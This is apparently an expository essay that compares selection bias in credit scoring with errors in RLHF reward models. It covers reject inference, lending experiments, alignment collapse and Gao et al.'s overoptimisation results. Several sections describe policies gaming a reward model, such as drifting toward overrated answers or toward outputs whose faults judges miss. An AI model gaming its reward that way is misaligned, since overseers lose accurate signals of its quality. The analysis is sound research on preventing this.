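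Neural networks can show the same bias. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning*, trained a small network to tell 18 good beans from 18 bad ones by their shape and speckles. When the network received feedback on every bean, it classified all 36 correctly. When it received feedback only on the beans it selected to eat, it recognised an average of 17.5 bad beans but only 12.6 good ones. The negative bias also extended to new kinds of bean, which the network rated at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.53 under full feedback. Another version counted each avoided bean as weak evidence of a bad one, much as some lenders label refused applicants as defaulters. This raised the number of good beans recognised only slightly, to 13.1.

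The simulation copied a computer game from an experiment with people. Fazio, Eiser and Shook reported in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* that the players had the same difficulty and learned the bad beans better than the good ones.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting, a name that goes back to *Apple Tasting and Nearly One-Sided Learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as a real example, since users often don't check the emails marked as spam.

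Raman and colleagues compare two versions of the problem. In one, every kind of apple is good except a single unknown kind. A learner that tastes everything makes at most one mistake, because the first rotten apple identifies the bad kind. In the other version, every kind is rotten except a single unknown kind. A learner that discards everything misses the good kind every time it appears and never finds out that it was good.

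In the second version, even the best learner's mistakes grow with the square root of the number of apples. Suppose 10,000 apples arrive and the learner tastes one in a hundred at random. It wastes about 100 tastes on rotten apples, and it may discard about 100 good ones before it tastes one. Tasting more often would find the good kind sooner but waste more tastes. If the learner could see every label, it would need to make only one mistake.

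*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner that chooses which apples to taste by fixed rules, rather than at random, can also succeed on any family of problems that is learnable when all the labels are visible. But it must still taste some apples that it currently estimates it should discard.

Outputs that a reward model overrates are like the single bad kind of apple, and outputs it underrates are like the single good kind. But the good apples keep arriving whatever the learner does, while no one can judge an unusual answer until the policy writes it.

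### When similar outputs repair an underrated one

The example of styles A and B treats the two as unrelated, so labels for A give no information about B. But reward models generalise from one output to another, which can sometimes correct the score of an underrated output. If the developer somehow knew that the two success rates add up to 140%, labels for A alone would be enough to infer that B's rate is 80%, and the policy would switch to B.

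Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when such a rescue happens for problems with finitely many options and possible reward functions. A greedy learner can get stuck if the problem has what they call a decoy, a false account of the rewards that is correct about the option the learner is using but makes that option look best. In the original example, the true rewards are 60% for A and 80% for B, and a decoy is 60% for A and 33% for B. As long as the policy uses only A, every label is equally likely under both accounts.

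If a greedy learner knows enough about the rewards to rule out every decoy, its losses become negligible over time. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one observation of each option, it has some chance of staying with the wrong option forever. That chance can be very small, and the theorem doesn't give its size for a language model.

Slivkins and colleagues then apply the test to common assumptions about rewards. If rewards are a linear function of an option's features and the situation is always the same, decoys exist in almost every problem. Varied situations can remove them, because the learner may discover a feature's effect in one situation and apply it in another. This requires the linear assumption. If the learner can assume only that similar options have similar rewards, it can get stuck in almost every problem even when situations vary.

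In RLHF, the prompts provide the varied situations. Suppose a policy has stopped giving frank answers to medical questions but still gives them to questions about code. If people value frankness equally in both, labels on the coding answers will raise the reward model's score for frank medical answers, and the policy may start to write them again. This won't work if the policy has stopped being frank on every topic. The coding labels can also mislead the reward model if people want something different from a medical answer. In the bean experiment, generalisation spread the mistake instead of correcting it.

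### Overrated outputs that survive retraining

Retraining corrects overrated outputs less reliably than the example of style C suggests. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) calls this correction corrective feedback, and explains that it works when the learner tries an overrated action and then sees its true reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead train on targets calculated from their own earlier estimates. If the target is wrong, trying the action more often does not bring the estimate closer to the truth.

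In RLHF the targets come from judges, and a judge who overlooks a fault supplies a wrong target. Suppose judges notice every bad answer in style A but miss half of the bad answers in style C, perhaps because the faults are in calculations that they don't check. If 60% of A answers and 40% of C answers are good, the judges will approve 60% of A answers and 70% of C answers. More labels make the 70% estimate more precise but don't correct it, so the policy uses C permanently.

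Each round of retraining removes overrated outputs whose faults the judges notice, so the overrated outputs that remain increasingly have faults the judges miss. A developer could therefore see judges report fewer faults while the real rate of faults stays the same or rises.

Another obstacle is a reward model that can't represent the true rewards. Its parameters affect many outputs at once, so correcting one score can disturb others. Robohub gives an example in which rare situations share parameters with common ones. The algorithm fits the common situations, but the errors in the rare ones remain and affect the targets for everything else.

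### Retraining a credit score on accepted applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues study what repeated retraining does when only accepted applicants have labels. They start from performative prediction, the study of models that change the population they are meant to predict. In the standard procedure, repeated risk minimisation, a lender deploys a model, collects data on the resulting population, fits a new model, and repeats. An earlier theorem shows that if the population doesn't respond too strongly to the model, this procedure settles on a stable model, one that best fits the population it brings about. But the theorem assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome.

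Valdrighi and colleagues show how much can go wrong without that assumption, using an example with two kinds of applicant. A single feature *x* equals −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%, and everyone would repay. The lender gives each applicant a score of *wx*, where the weight *w* can be anything from 0 to some maximum. It accepts applicants who score zero or more, and uses the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to convert a score *s* into a predicted chance of repayment.

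If the lender could see every outcome, the best weight would be zero, because any higher weight improves the predictions for the 10% but worsens them for the 90%. Once the lender deploys a weight above zero, it accepts only applicants with *x* = +1. They all repay, and a higher weight always fits them better. The next model therefore has the maximum weight, which is the furthest from the best one. The population never responds to the model in this example, so the error comes from selection alone.

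| What the lender fits, with a maximum weight of 5 | Fitted weight | Predicted repayment, *x* = +1 | Predicted repayment, *x* = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All outcomes | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Accepted applicants only | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Accepted applicants, plus a worst-case loss for the others | 0.105 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| The truth | | 100% | 100% |

The example relies on a model that can't represent the true repayment rates. Its score has no constant term, so raising one group's score lowers the other's, and even the lender that sees everything predicts 50% for people who always repay. If the lender adds a constant, *b*, so that the score is *wx* + *b*, the model can predict repayment for everyone with a large *b* and a *w* of zero.

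The accepted applicants' data aren't enough to find that solution, because these applicants all have *x* = +1 and so their data constrain only the sum *w* + *b*. Gradient descent, the usual way to train such a model, raises *w* and *b* by equal amounts. The refused group's score is *b* − *w*, so it doesn't change. The better model no longer becomes increasingly certain that these people will default, but if the first version refused them, every later version will too.

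The table's third row uses the remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose. For each refused applicant, the lender needs a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* on the chance of repayment. If nothing is known, these are 0 and 1. Write ℓ₁ for the model's loss (its penalty for a poor prediction) if the applicant would repay, ℓ₀ for the loss if they would default, and Δ for ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. If the true chance of repayment is α, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ. This is a straight line in α, so it is largest at one of the two limits. The lender then trains on

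$$\ell_0 + \log\left(e^{l\Delta} + e^{u\Delta}\right)$$

which is always at least as large as the expected loss at the worse limit, and is smooth enough for ordinary training methods. Accepted applicants keep their normal loss.

With limits of 0 and 1, the worst-case loss penalises confident predictions in either direction about the refused group. In the two-group example, it lowers the fitted weight from 5 to about 0.105, close to the full-information answer of zero. But the refused applicants' score is now −0.105, still below the cut-off, so the lender keeps refusing 90% of its good customers.

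Valdrighi and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. For a linear score with the standard logistic loss, the distance between one worst-case update and the update from complete data is at most

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-O)(u-l)\right]$$

where *O* is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for refused ones, *R* is the greatest possible length of an applicant's feature vector, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. The bound shrinks if the lender refuses fewer people or knows more about those it refuses. Over many rounds, the model stays within a fixed distance of the stable model that complete data would have produced, provided the population responds weakly enough for the original theorem to apply. It may not settle on any one model. The stable model need not be the best one either, and finding the best would take deliberate experiments.

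A lender can narrow the limits by assuming that the chance of repayment changes only slowly between similar applicants, so a refused applicant's chance must be close to that of the most similar accepted applicants. In a simulated lending market where Valdrighi and colleagues knew the correct rate of change, this assumption cut the average gap between the limits to about 0.08 after 400 rounds. The resulting model was closer to the stable one than the models from any other method they tried without complete labels. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as well as one that trained only on the latest accepted applicants.

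Under a fixed cut-off, data on accepted applicants can't show how fast repayment changes among those refused. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated this rate from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A language model developer would need a similar limit on how fast people's judgements change between similar texts. Such a limit seems hard to justify, because adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

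### How the policy changes the next reward model

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the equivalent loop for language models. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. Policy training maximises *J*(θ, φ), the average reward score minus the KL penalty. Reward model training minimises *L*(θ, φ), the reward model's error on the outputs that the policy produces. *J* and *L* each depend on both sets of parameters.

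Let φ\*(θ) be the reward model that results from retraining on the outputs of policy θ. The policy's score after this retraining is

$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$$

A small change in θ affects *F* directly, by changing the outputs, and indirectly, by changing the reward model that will score them. The chain rule of calculus adds the two effects:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

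The remaining task is to find how the retrained reward model moves when the policy does. At its minimum, the slope of *L* with respect to φ is zero. It must still be zero after the policy changes and the reward model is refitted, so the total change in the slope is zero as well:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\, \partial \theta} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = 0$$

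Solving for the last factor and substituting it gives the result:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\, \partial \theta}$$

The first term is the usual one, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering term because it measures how the policy's outputs steer the next reward model. Standard iterated RLHF retrains the reward model but computes only the first term when updating the policy.

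The earlier example of a reward model that can only add a fixed amount per word also shows the effect this omission can have. Suppose the policy controls only the length of its answers, *y*, in hundreds of words, and there is no KL penalty. The answers' true quality is 6*y* − *y*², which is highest at 300 words and falls to zero at 600. The reward model gives *w* points per hundred words. After each round, the developer refits it to the policy's current answers, which gives *w* = 6 − *y*.

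| Current length | True quality | Points per 100 words after refitting | Score of current answers | Predicted score with 100 more words | True quality with 100 more words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 words | 9 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| 400 words | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| 500 words | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 600 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −7 |

In every round the reward model scores the current answers perfectly and is wrong only about longer ones. By the time people have judged those, the policy is about to produce even longer answers. The usual term in this case is *w*, or 6 − *y*, where *y* is the answer's length in hundreds of words. With that term alone, training stops only at 600 words, where quality is zero. The steering term is −*y*. Adding it gives 6 − 2*y*, so training stops at 300 words, where quality is highest.

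Gauthier and colleagues call this kind of failure alignment collapse. They write in their abstract that feedback on bad outputs reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. Their account in an appendix is closer to the length example. There, the reward model may well correct each error, but only after the policy has moved towards another region that the reward model scores inaccurately.

As in the lending example, much of the trouble comes from a model that is too simple. This is consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' small simulations, in which either a larger reward model or a complete history of labels largely prevented collapse. Old data did not help in the lending simulation, presumably because earlier models had refused mostly the same people. A history of labels can keep a reward model from forgetting how people judged earlier outputs, but it contains nothing about outputs that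 no earlier policy produced.

The steering term might seem to solve the problem of underrated outputs too. Gauthier and colleagues show that including it is equivalent to adjusting the reward for each output. In a simplified version for reward models trained on squared error, the adjustment is

$$-\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r \rVert^2$$

where *r* is the output's score, *U* is its true quality, and the last factor measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. Overrated outputs lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

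Two things limit this for behaviour that a policy avoids. The policy's update averages over outputs it has sampled, so the bonus for an output it never produces has no effect. The formula also needs the true quality, which is missing. Gauthier and colleagues propose estimating the error from how much a score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. But if nobody has judged outputs of a certain kind, their scores change only through generalisation from other outputs, so a small change could mean either that the score is right or that there was no evidence about it.

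Even the full gradient maximises *F*, the retrained reward model's score, which may differ from true quality. The two are equal in the length example because the labels are accurate and the refitted model matches them exactly at the current length. If judges overlook certain faults, their approval replaces true quality in the calculation. A policy trained with the steering term would then move towards outputs that will win approval after retraining, including those whose faults the judges miss.

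The derivation also assumes that *L* is strongly convex in φ, meaning that the reward model's loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Each policy then has exactly one best reward model, which changes smoothly as the policy changes, and the matrix in square brackets has an inverse.

Large neural networks violate this assumption. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, gives different parameters but identical scores, so the best setting is hardly ever unique. In networks with many more parameters than they need, the parameters can also change in some directions without affecting the loss. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledged the problem and measured the curvature in one of their simulations, which used a small network. At all 81 points they checked during training, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. The reward model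 a developer gets from retraining such a network depends partly on where training starts, so the formula can at best describe small changes around that result.

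## Lending experiments that gave loans to applicants who would have been refused

To test a
 credit score corrected for refused applicants directly, a lender can grant loans to some applicants whatever their score, wait to see who repays, and use those outcomes to grade scores built without them. The lender's usual records can't provide this test because they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Testing only on accepted applicants leaves the same gap as in the training data, and filling that gap with estimated outcomes means checking one estimate against another. *Solving Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring* reports that Hand and Henley considered granting loans in this way the only robust approach to reject inference.

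Kozodoi and colleagues list 28 earlier studies of reject inference, only seven of which had test data that represented all applicants. Four of those seven used the same British dataset. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) concede that reject inference may work well for other lenders, but add that those lenders will usually be unable to tell whether it does.

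### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

The British data came from a lender that occasionally accepted almost every applicant to build an unselected database. It also recorded which of them it would normally have refused. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2004) used data on 12,208 people who applied in 1997. About 35% of them turned out bad, meaning the lender passed the account to debt recovery within 12 months.

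The main measure in these studies is AUC, short for area under the curve. AUC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen good applicant as safer than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the lender's cut-off or measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

The lender would normally have accepted about two thirds of these applicants. When tested on all applicants, a model trained only on that group had an AUC of .7818, and one trained on everybody had an AUC of .7837, so leaving out the other applicants' outcomes made little difference. Banasik and Crook think this is because nearly 30% of the normally acceptable applicants defaulted, which gave the model plenty of defaults to learn from.

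Crook and Banasik simulated a stricter lender to see what it would lose. They built an "old" score from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales. The Scottish applicants stood in for earlier applicants, whose data a real lender would have used to build its old score. Crook and Banasik then trained new models on the best-ranked 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the English and Welsh applicants, as if the lender had refused the rest.

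| Share accepted | AUC when tested on accepted applicants | AUC when tested on all applicants | AUC on all applicants after reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | .8654 | .7821 | .7374 |
| 40% | .8249 | .7932 | .7104 |
| 60% | .8175 | .8009 | .7920 |
| 80% | .8108 | .8039 | .8036 |
| Everyone | .8049 | .8049 | .8049 |

Even the strictest cut-off reduced the real AUC by only .0228, and part of that is probably due to having a fifth as much training data. The effect on testing was much larger. A lender that accepted 20% would have expected an AUC of .8654 but got .7821. It would also have expected to classify 89% of applicants correctly, but the true figure was 70%, compared with 67% for calling every applicant good. Crook and Banasik call this error "accept analysis delusion". Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample Selection Bias in Credit Scoring Models*, had already found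 that the overestimate grows as the lender becomes more selective.

Reweighting lowered the AUC at every cut-off. Banasik and Crook show why for the case where the lender accepts 20% of applicants. The weights depended on an estimate of each applicant's chance of acceptance, which only approximated the old score. The estimate implied that the lender should have refused 167 of the 1,289 people it accepted, so those 167 had to represent all 5,157 refused applicants in the training data. According to the paper's counts, only 10% of the 167 were bad, compared with 39% of the refused. The 167 had done well on the old score for reasons the estimate missed, so they were poor stand-ins for people who had done badly.

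The other corrections mostly made no difference. Labelling refused applicants by a cut-off and refitting the model lowered the share of applicants classified correctly from 70.2% to 69.8%. Crook and Banasik judged the method "both useless and harmless". Banasik and Crook also tried the bivariate probit, a version of Heckman's correction for yes-or-no outcomes, which raised the AUC from .7842 to .7844. The estimated correlation between the unrecorded influences on acceptance and those on repayment was −.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the method had almost nothing to correct. Combining the bivariate probit with reweighting reduced correct classifications from 70% to 57%.

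Knowing the true share of bad applicants would have helped much more than any of these methods. For the strictest lender, complete data would have raised correct classifications from 70.2% to 73.7%. Keeping the existing model but setting the cut-off to match the true share would have raised them to 72.6%, more than two thirds of the possible gain. A lender could estimate that share to within about seven percentage points by approving 200 applicants at random.

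### Correcting the training data at a Spanish lender

Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, an online lender that made very small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo recorded 2,409 features of each application, from stated income to the time spent filling in the form. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind.

| Group | Applications | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
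| Accepted by an earlier score | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If the random sample in the third group represents the same population, roughly 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have been bad. The 18,047 refusals in the second group can't be a complete record of the refusals, though, because even if every one of them had defaulted, the bad rate for the first two groups together would be only 58%, lower than in the random sample.

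Kozodoi and colleagues trained scores on accepted applicants, with and without corrections, and tested them all on the random sample. Most of the scores used XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees.

The crudest correction adds all the refused applicants to the training data as bad. At Monedo this mislabels perhaps one in five of them, and it trains the new scoring model to repeat the old one's refusals. For cut-off labelling, the researchers labelled a refused applicant as bad if their predicted chance of default was above 50%.

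Parceling keeps some of the uncertainty that a cut-off removes. It sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk. If 30% of the accepted applicants in a band were bad, it randomly picks 30% of the refused applicants in that band and labels them bad. An analyst who believes refused applicants are riskier than predicted can multiply the 30% by two or three. Kozodoi and colleagues tried multipliers of two and three but settled on one, which assumes no extra risk.

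For reweighting, they used a decision tree to divide applicants into up to 100 groups, then set each group's weight by comparing its share of accepted applicants with its share of a more representative sample. For Heckman's correction, they predicted acceptance from 30 features, then gave XGBoost the resulting correction term along with all the other features.

| Method | AUC | Bad rate among the safest 20–40% |
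| --- | --- | --- |
| Label all refused applicants bad | .6676 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | .7444 | 30.2% |
| Ignore refused applicants | .7984 | 23.9% |
| Cut-off labelling | .8033 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman | .8034 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | .8038 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | .8040 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .8166 | 22.1% |

The best result came from bias-aware self-learning, which the researchers developed from a method in Kozodoi (2019), *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. It labels only the refused applicants about whom a simple model is most confident:

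1. An algorithm measures how similar each refused applicant is to the accepted ones, and the lender drops the extremes. At Monedo the chosen settings dropped about 1%.
2. The lender draws a random 30% of those who remain.
3. A logistic regression trained on accepted applicants predicts their risk. The lender labels the safest 1% good and the riskiest 2% bad, and leaves the rest unlabelled.
4. XGBoost trains on the accepted applicants plus the newly labelled ones.
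5. The lender repeats steps 2 to 4 up to five times, and stops sooner if the score's estimated performance no longer improves.

With these settings, the first round labels only about 160 of the 18,047 refused applicants. No one has observed their repayment, so by Hand and Henley's argument any improvement must come from an assumption, probably that the trends among accepted applicants continue among refused ones. If accepted applicants have debts of up to €5,000, a decision tree treats a debt of €20,000 like one of €5,000. Logistic regression extends the trend and predicts a higher risk, and XGBoost is then trained on labels based on that prediction.

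In simulations where Kozodoi and colleagues knew every outcome, their method, bias-aware self-learning, worked best when it labelled between 3% and 9% of refused applicants. Methods that labelled everyone made the training data's features match the population almost exactly, but errors in the labels made the scores worse. Bias-aware self-learning recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing outcomes, and it helped only when the simulated lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. Heckman's correction did better only when staff overrode more than 20% of the score's decisions, which would be unusual at an automated lender like Monedo.

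The paper's standard errors of about .001 for Monedo understate the uncertainty, because they come from averaging 100 results that all reuse the same 1,967 test loans. The uncertainty from having only that many loans is about .01. Comparisons between methods are more precise because every method was tested on the same loans, so the improvement from .7984 to .8166 may well be real. The four methods between .8033 and .8040 are too close to rank. The reweighting result also appears to use weights based on the random sample's own features, which most lenders wouldn't have. Reweighting without those features reached at most .8029.

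### Testing on accepted applicants

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger problem in how lenders test their scores. In one simulation, 70% of applicants would default, and the lender accepted the 15% of each batch that its score rated safest, then retrained the score on them. The default rate among accepted applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%, was 1.4% when tested on past accepted applicants, but the true rate was 21%.

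Much of this gap arises because the two percentages describe different people. The safest 20–40% of the safest 15% are roughly the safest 3–6% of all applicants. The estimate of 1.4% was also impossible for the population as a whole. If only 30% of applicants are good and a lender accepts 40%, at least a quarter of those it accepts must be bad. Even a perfect score would have a bad rate of about 7%, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

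The proposed remedy, Bayesian evaluation, includes refused applicants in the test. An earlier score gives each of them a probability of default. The lender uses these probabilities to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, measures the new score's performance on all applicants, and averages the results over many draws.

Suppose a new score would accept 100 people. The lender accepted 60 of them in the past, and 6 defaulted. It refused the other 40, each with a 30% chance of default under the old score. Testing only on the accepted applicants gives a default rate of 10%, while Bayesian evaluation adds 12 expected defaults among the refused applicants, which raises the rate to 18%.

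In the simulation, this reduced the typical error in the estimated bad rate from 20 percentage points to 9. The random sample then allowed a test on real loans.

| Test method | Typical error in estimated AUC | Typical error in estimated bad rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted applicants only | .1234 | .0356 |
| Accepted applicants, reweighted | .1277 | .0315 |
| Bayesian evaluation | .0111 | .0130 |

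An error of .1234 is nearly seven times the improvement in AUC from the best training method. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites two studies besides the Monedo one in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms.

Bayesian evaluation works better than reject inference, though it uses no more information about refused applicants, because its guesses about them can be less accurate. Training labels have to be right about particular kinds of people, while a test mainly needs to reflect that the refused group is much riskier. In the simulations, even badly corrupted probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants. But if the earlier score is wrong about a whole class of people, the evaluation will be wrong about them too. If the score under test also supplies the probabilities,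 the evaluation partly measures how good that score would be if its own predictions were true.

### What the improvements are worth

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training earns $2.97 more per loan and better evaluation $29.27 more. Both figures use the same formula for average profit:

$$\text{profit} = A(1+i)(1 - p \times \text{LGD}) - A$$

Here *A* is the amount lent, *i* is the interest rate and *p* is the bad rate. LGD (loss given default) is the share of the repayment due that the lender loses when a borrower defaults. The researchers took an average loan of $375 and an interest rate of 17.33% from US loan statistics, and assumed an average LGD of 50%.

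On these assumptions, lending is profitable only while the bad rate stays below about 30%, so a lender that underestimates its bad rate may accept so many people that the average loan loses money. The $29.27 comes from a scenario in which a lender uses each test method to choose what share of applicants to accept, from 10% to 50%. The advantage shrinks if LGD is very low or very high, because every method then leads to the same share.

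The $2.97 matches the gain over reweighting, and the same formula gives $3.89 over ignoring refused applicants. The $29.27 doesn't fit another figure in the paper, which puts the largest gain from Bayesian evaluation at 5.67 cents per dollar lent. That would be about $21 on a $375 loan, which is still more than five times $3.89.

Under the same assumptions, a random-approval sample in which 66% of borrowers are bad would lose an average of about $80 per loan, or roughly $158,000 across 1,967 loans.

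### Random approvals since then

No newer study seems to have tested reject inference on a lender's random-approval sample. The closest is Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who studied a lender that deliberately approves a fraction of the applicants it would refuse. In their experiments on three real-world datasets, approving 2–5% was enough to show how badly selection had distorted the lender's picture of applicants. Approving them also improved the quality of the lender's refusals, even though the lender should never do so if judged by accuracy. Bücker also cites their finding that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while recall (the share of relevant cases the model catches) collapses.

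Most recent work still lacks outcomes for refused applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the US lender LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans and 337,277 refusals. The application details for the two groups aren't fully comparable either, because the refusals show the amount requested, while the loans may show a smaller amount set by the lender. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a new method and a new measure for judging such methods. Its evaluation needs the new measure because the usual ones require known outcomes.

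Economists have run random-approval experiments to learn whether credit helps borrowers. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* describes a Nigerian trial in 2019 and 2020 that automatically approved half of its participants, regardless of credit score. *Expanding Credit Access* reports on a South African lender that encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants from just below its cut-off. The Standard's *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income* covers a study of 20,092 borrowers in Kenya, which focused on people whom the lender Tala approved at random despite profiles that suggested refusal. Researchers could also use the repayment records from trials like these to test reject inference in other countries, although the South African trial covers only borderline cases.

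Researchers can also track refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. AM 920 The Answer's *No credit history?* (2025) describes a study that did this through a national credit registry. This method costs the first lender nothing, but it provides outcomes only for applicants whom a second lender accepted.

### From loans to reward models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on reward models. The lesson most likely to carry over is that testing on selected cases can overestimate accuracy. A developer that tests a reward model on held-out comparisons, with answers all written by the same old policy, is like a lender that tests only on accepted applicants. The reward model could be much more accurate on those comparisons than on a new policy's answers. In the British data, the overestimate grew as the cut-off became stricter, and a stricter cut-off would correspond to an old policy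 that wrote a narrower range of answers.

The British results also suggest that the quality of the accepted cases matters, since reject inference added little when nearly 30% of accepted applicants were bad. Similarly, a policy that still writes many bad answers gives its reward model more examples of what to avoid than a well-trained policy does.

Bayesian evaluation would be harder to apply to reward models. Monedo had records of its refused applicants and an old score that was roughly accurate for them. A developer has similar records only for outputs that the policy wrote and no one judged, and the obvious source of probabilities is the reward model itself. Unlike Monedo's applicants, a policy trains against the score. In the earlier example with four answers, the reward model gave the bad answer C the highest score. Bayesian evaluation based on that score would mostly count C as good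 and so confirm the mistake. It would also omit any answer that the policy never wrote.

The evidence for Bayesian evaluation on real loans comes from one lender in one country, where two thirds of randomly approved borrowers were bad. The outcomes were also simpler than human preferences. Each loan was either good or bad, so the lender could improve its decisions just by learning the overall share of bad applicants and moving its cut-off. This adjustment provided more than two thirds of the possible gain in the British data, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no equivalent number to correct, because only the differences between its scores matter.

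## Simulations with a fixed set of judgements

Kozodoi and colleagues could test credit scores on all kinds of applicants only because a lender had made nearly 2,000 loans without scoring the applicants, most of which went bad. Researchers who study reward models can run a similar test cheaply by replacing human judges with a program and treating its scores as the truth.

In the usual design, a large reward model acts as the judge. It compares pairs of answers from the starting policy, and a smaller reward model learns from those comparisons. The policy then trains against the smaller model, as in ordinary RLHF. At any point, the researchers can run the large model on the policy's latest answers to get the true reward and see whether it still rises along with the learned score. If the judge labels nothing new while the policy trains, the simulated developer gets no further evidence about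 whether the learned score is still accurate.

### A game score as the judge

Early versions of the design used video games, which have a built-in score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the score. A judge compared clips of one or two seconds, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained against the reward model. The judge was a paid contractor in some runs and, in others, a program that chose whichever clip had the higher score.

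The judge normally compared new clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the agents did worse. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so their rallies went on almost endlessly. Beginners lose most rallies, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few winning shots. The reward model would then have been trained on many examples of what to avoid but few of good play.

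A reward model can fail when reused to train a new agent, even if its judgements were collected throughout the first agent's training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model for Atari games and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score for the new agent kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. The labels had come from the first agent's play, and the new agent could reach situations that the first one never had.

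### How far a policy can train against fixed labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same effect in language models. Their judge was a reward model from the InstructGPT project with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside a tenth of these pairs for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

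They optimised against these reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the starting policy writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's true reward counts as zero, the true reward closely followed these curves:

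$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. When a curve returns to zero, the policy is no better than when it started, even though its learned score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

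Best-of-*n* sampling can only select answers that the starting policy wrote, and it can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely. The true reward still fell when *n* was large, so a policy can overoptimise without leaving its original support. This can happen if the reward model overrates some rare answers. An answer that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 attempts will turn up in about 10% of batches of 1,000.

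Ordinary noise in the scores wouldn't produce this fall. Suppose the learned score is the true reward *X* plus an independent error *Z*, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting high scores then partly selects lucky errors, so each extra point of score brings only

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point, but the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models' errors must have had some other form. Errors that grow as the policy moves away from the labelled answers would fit.

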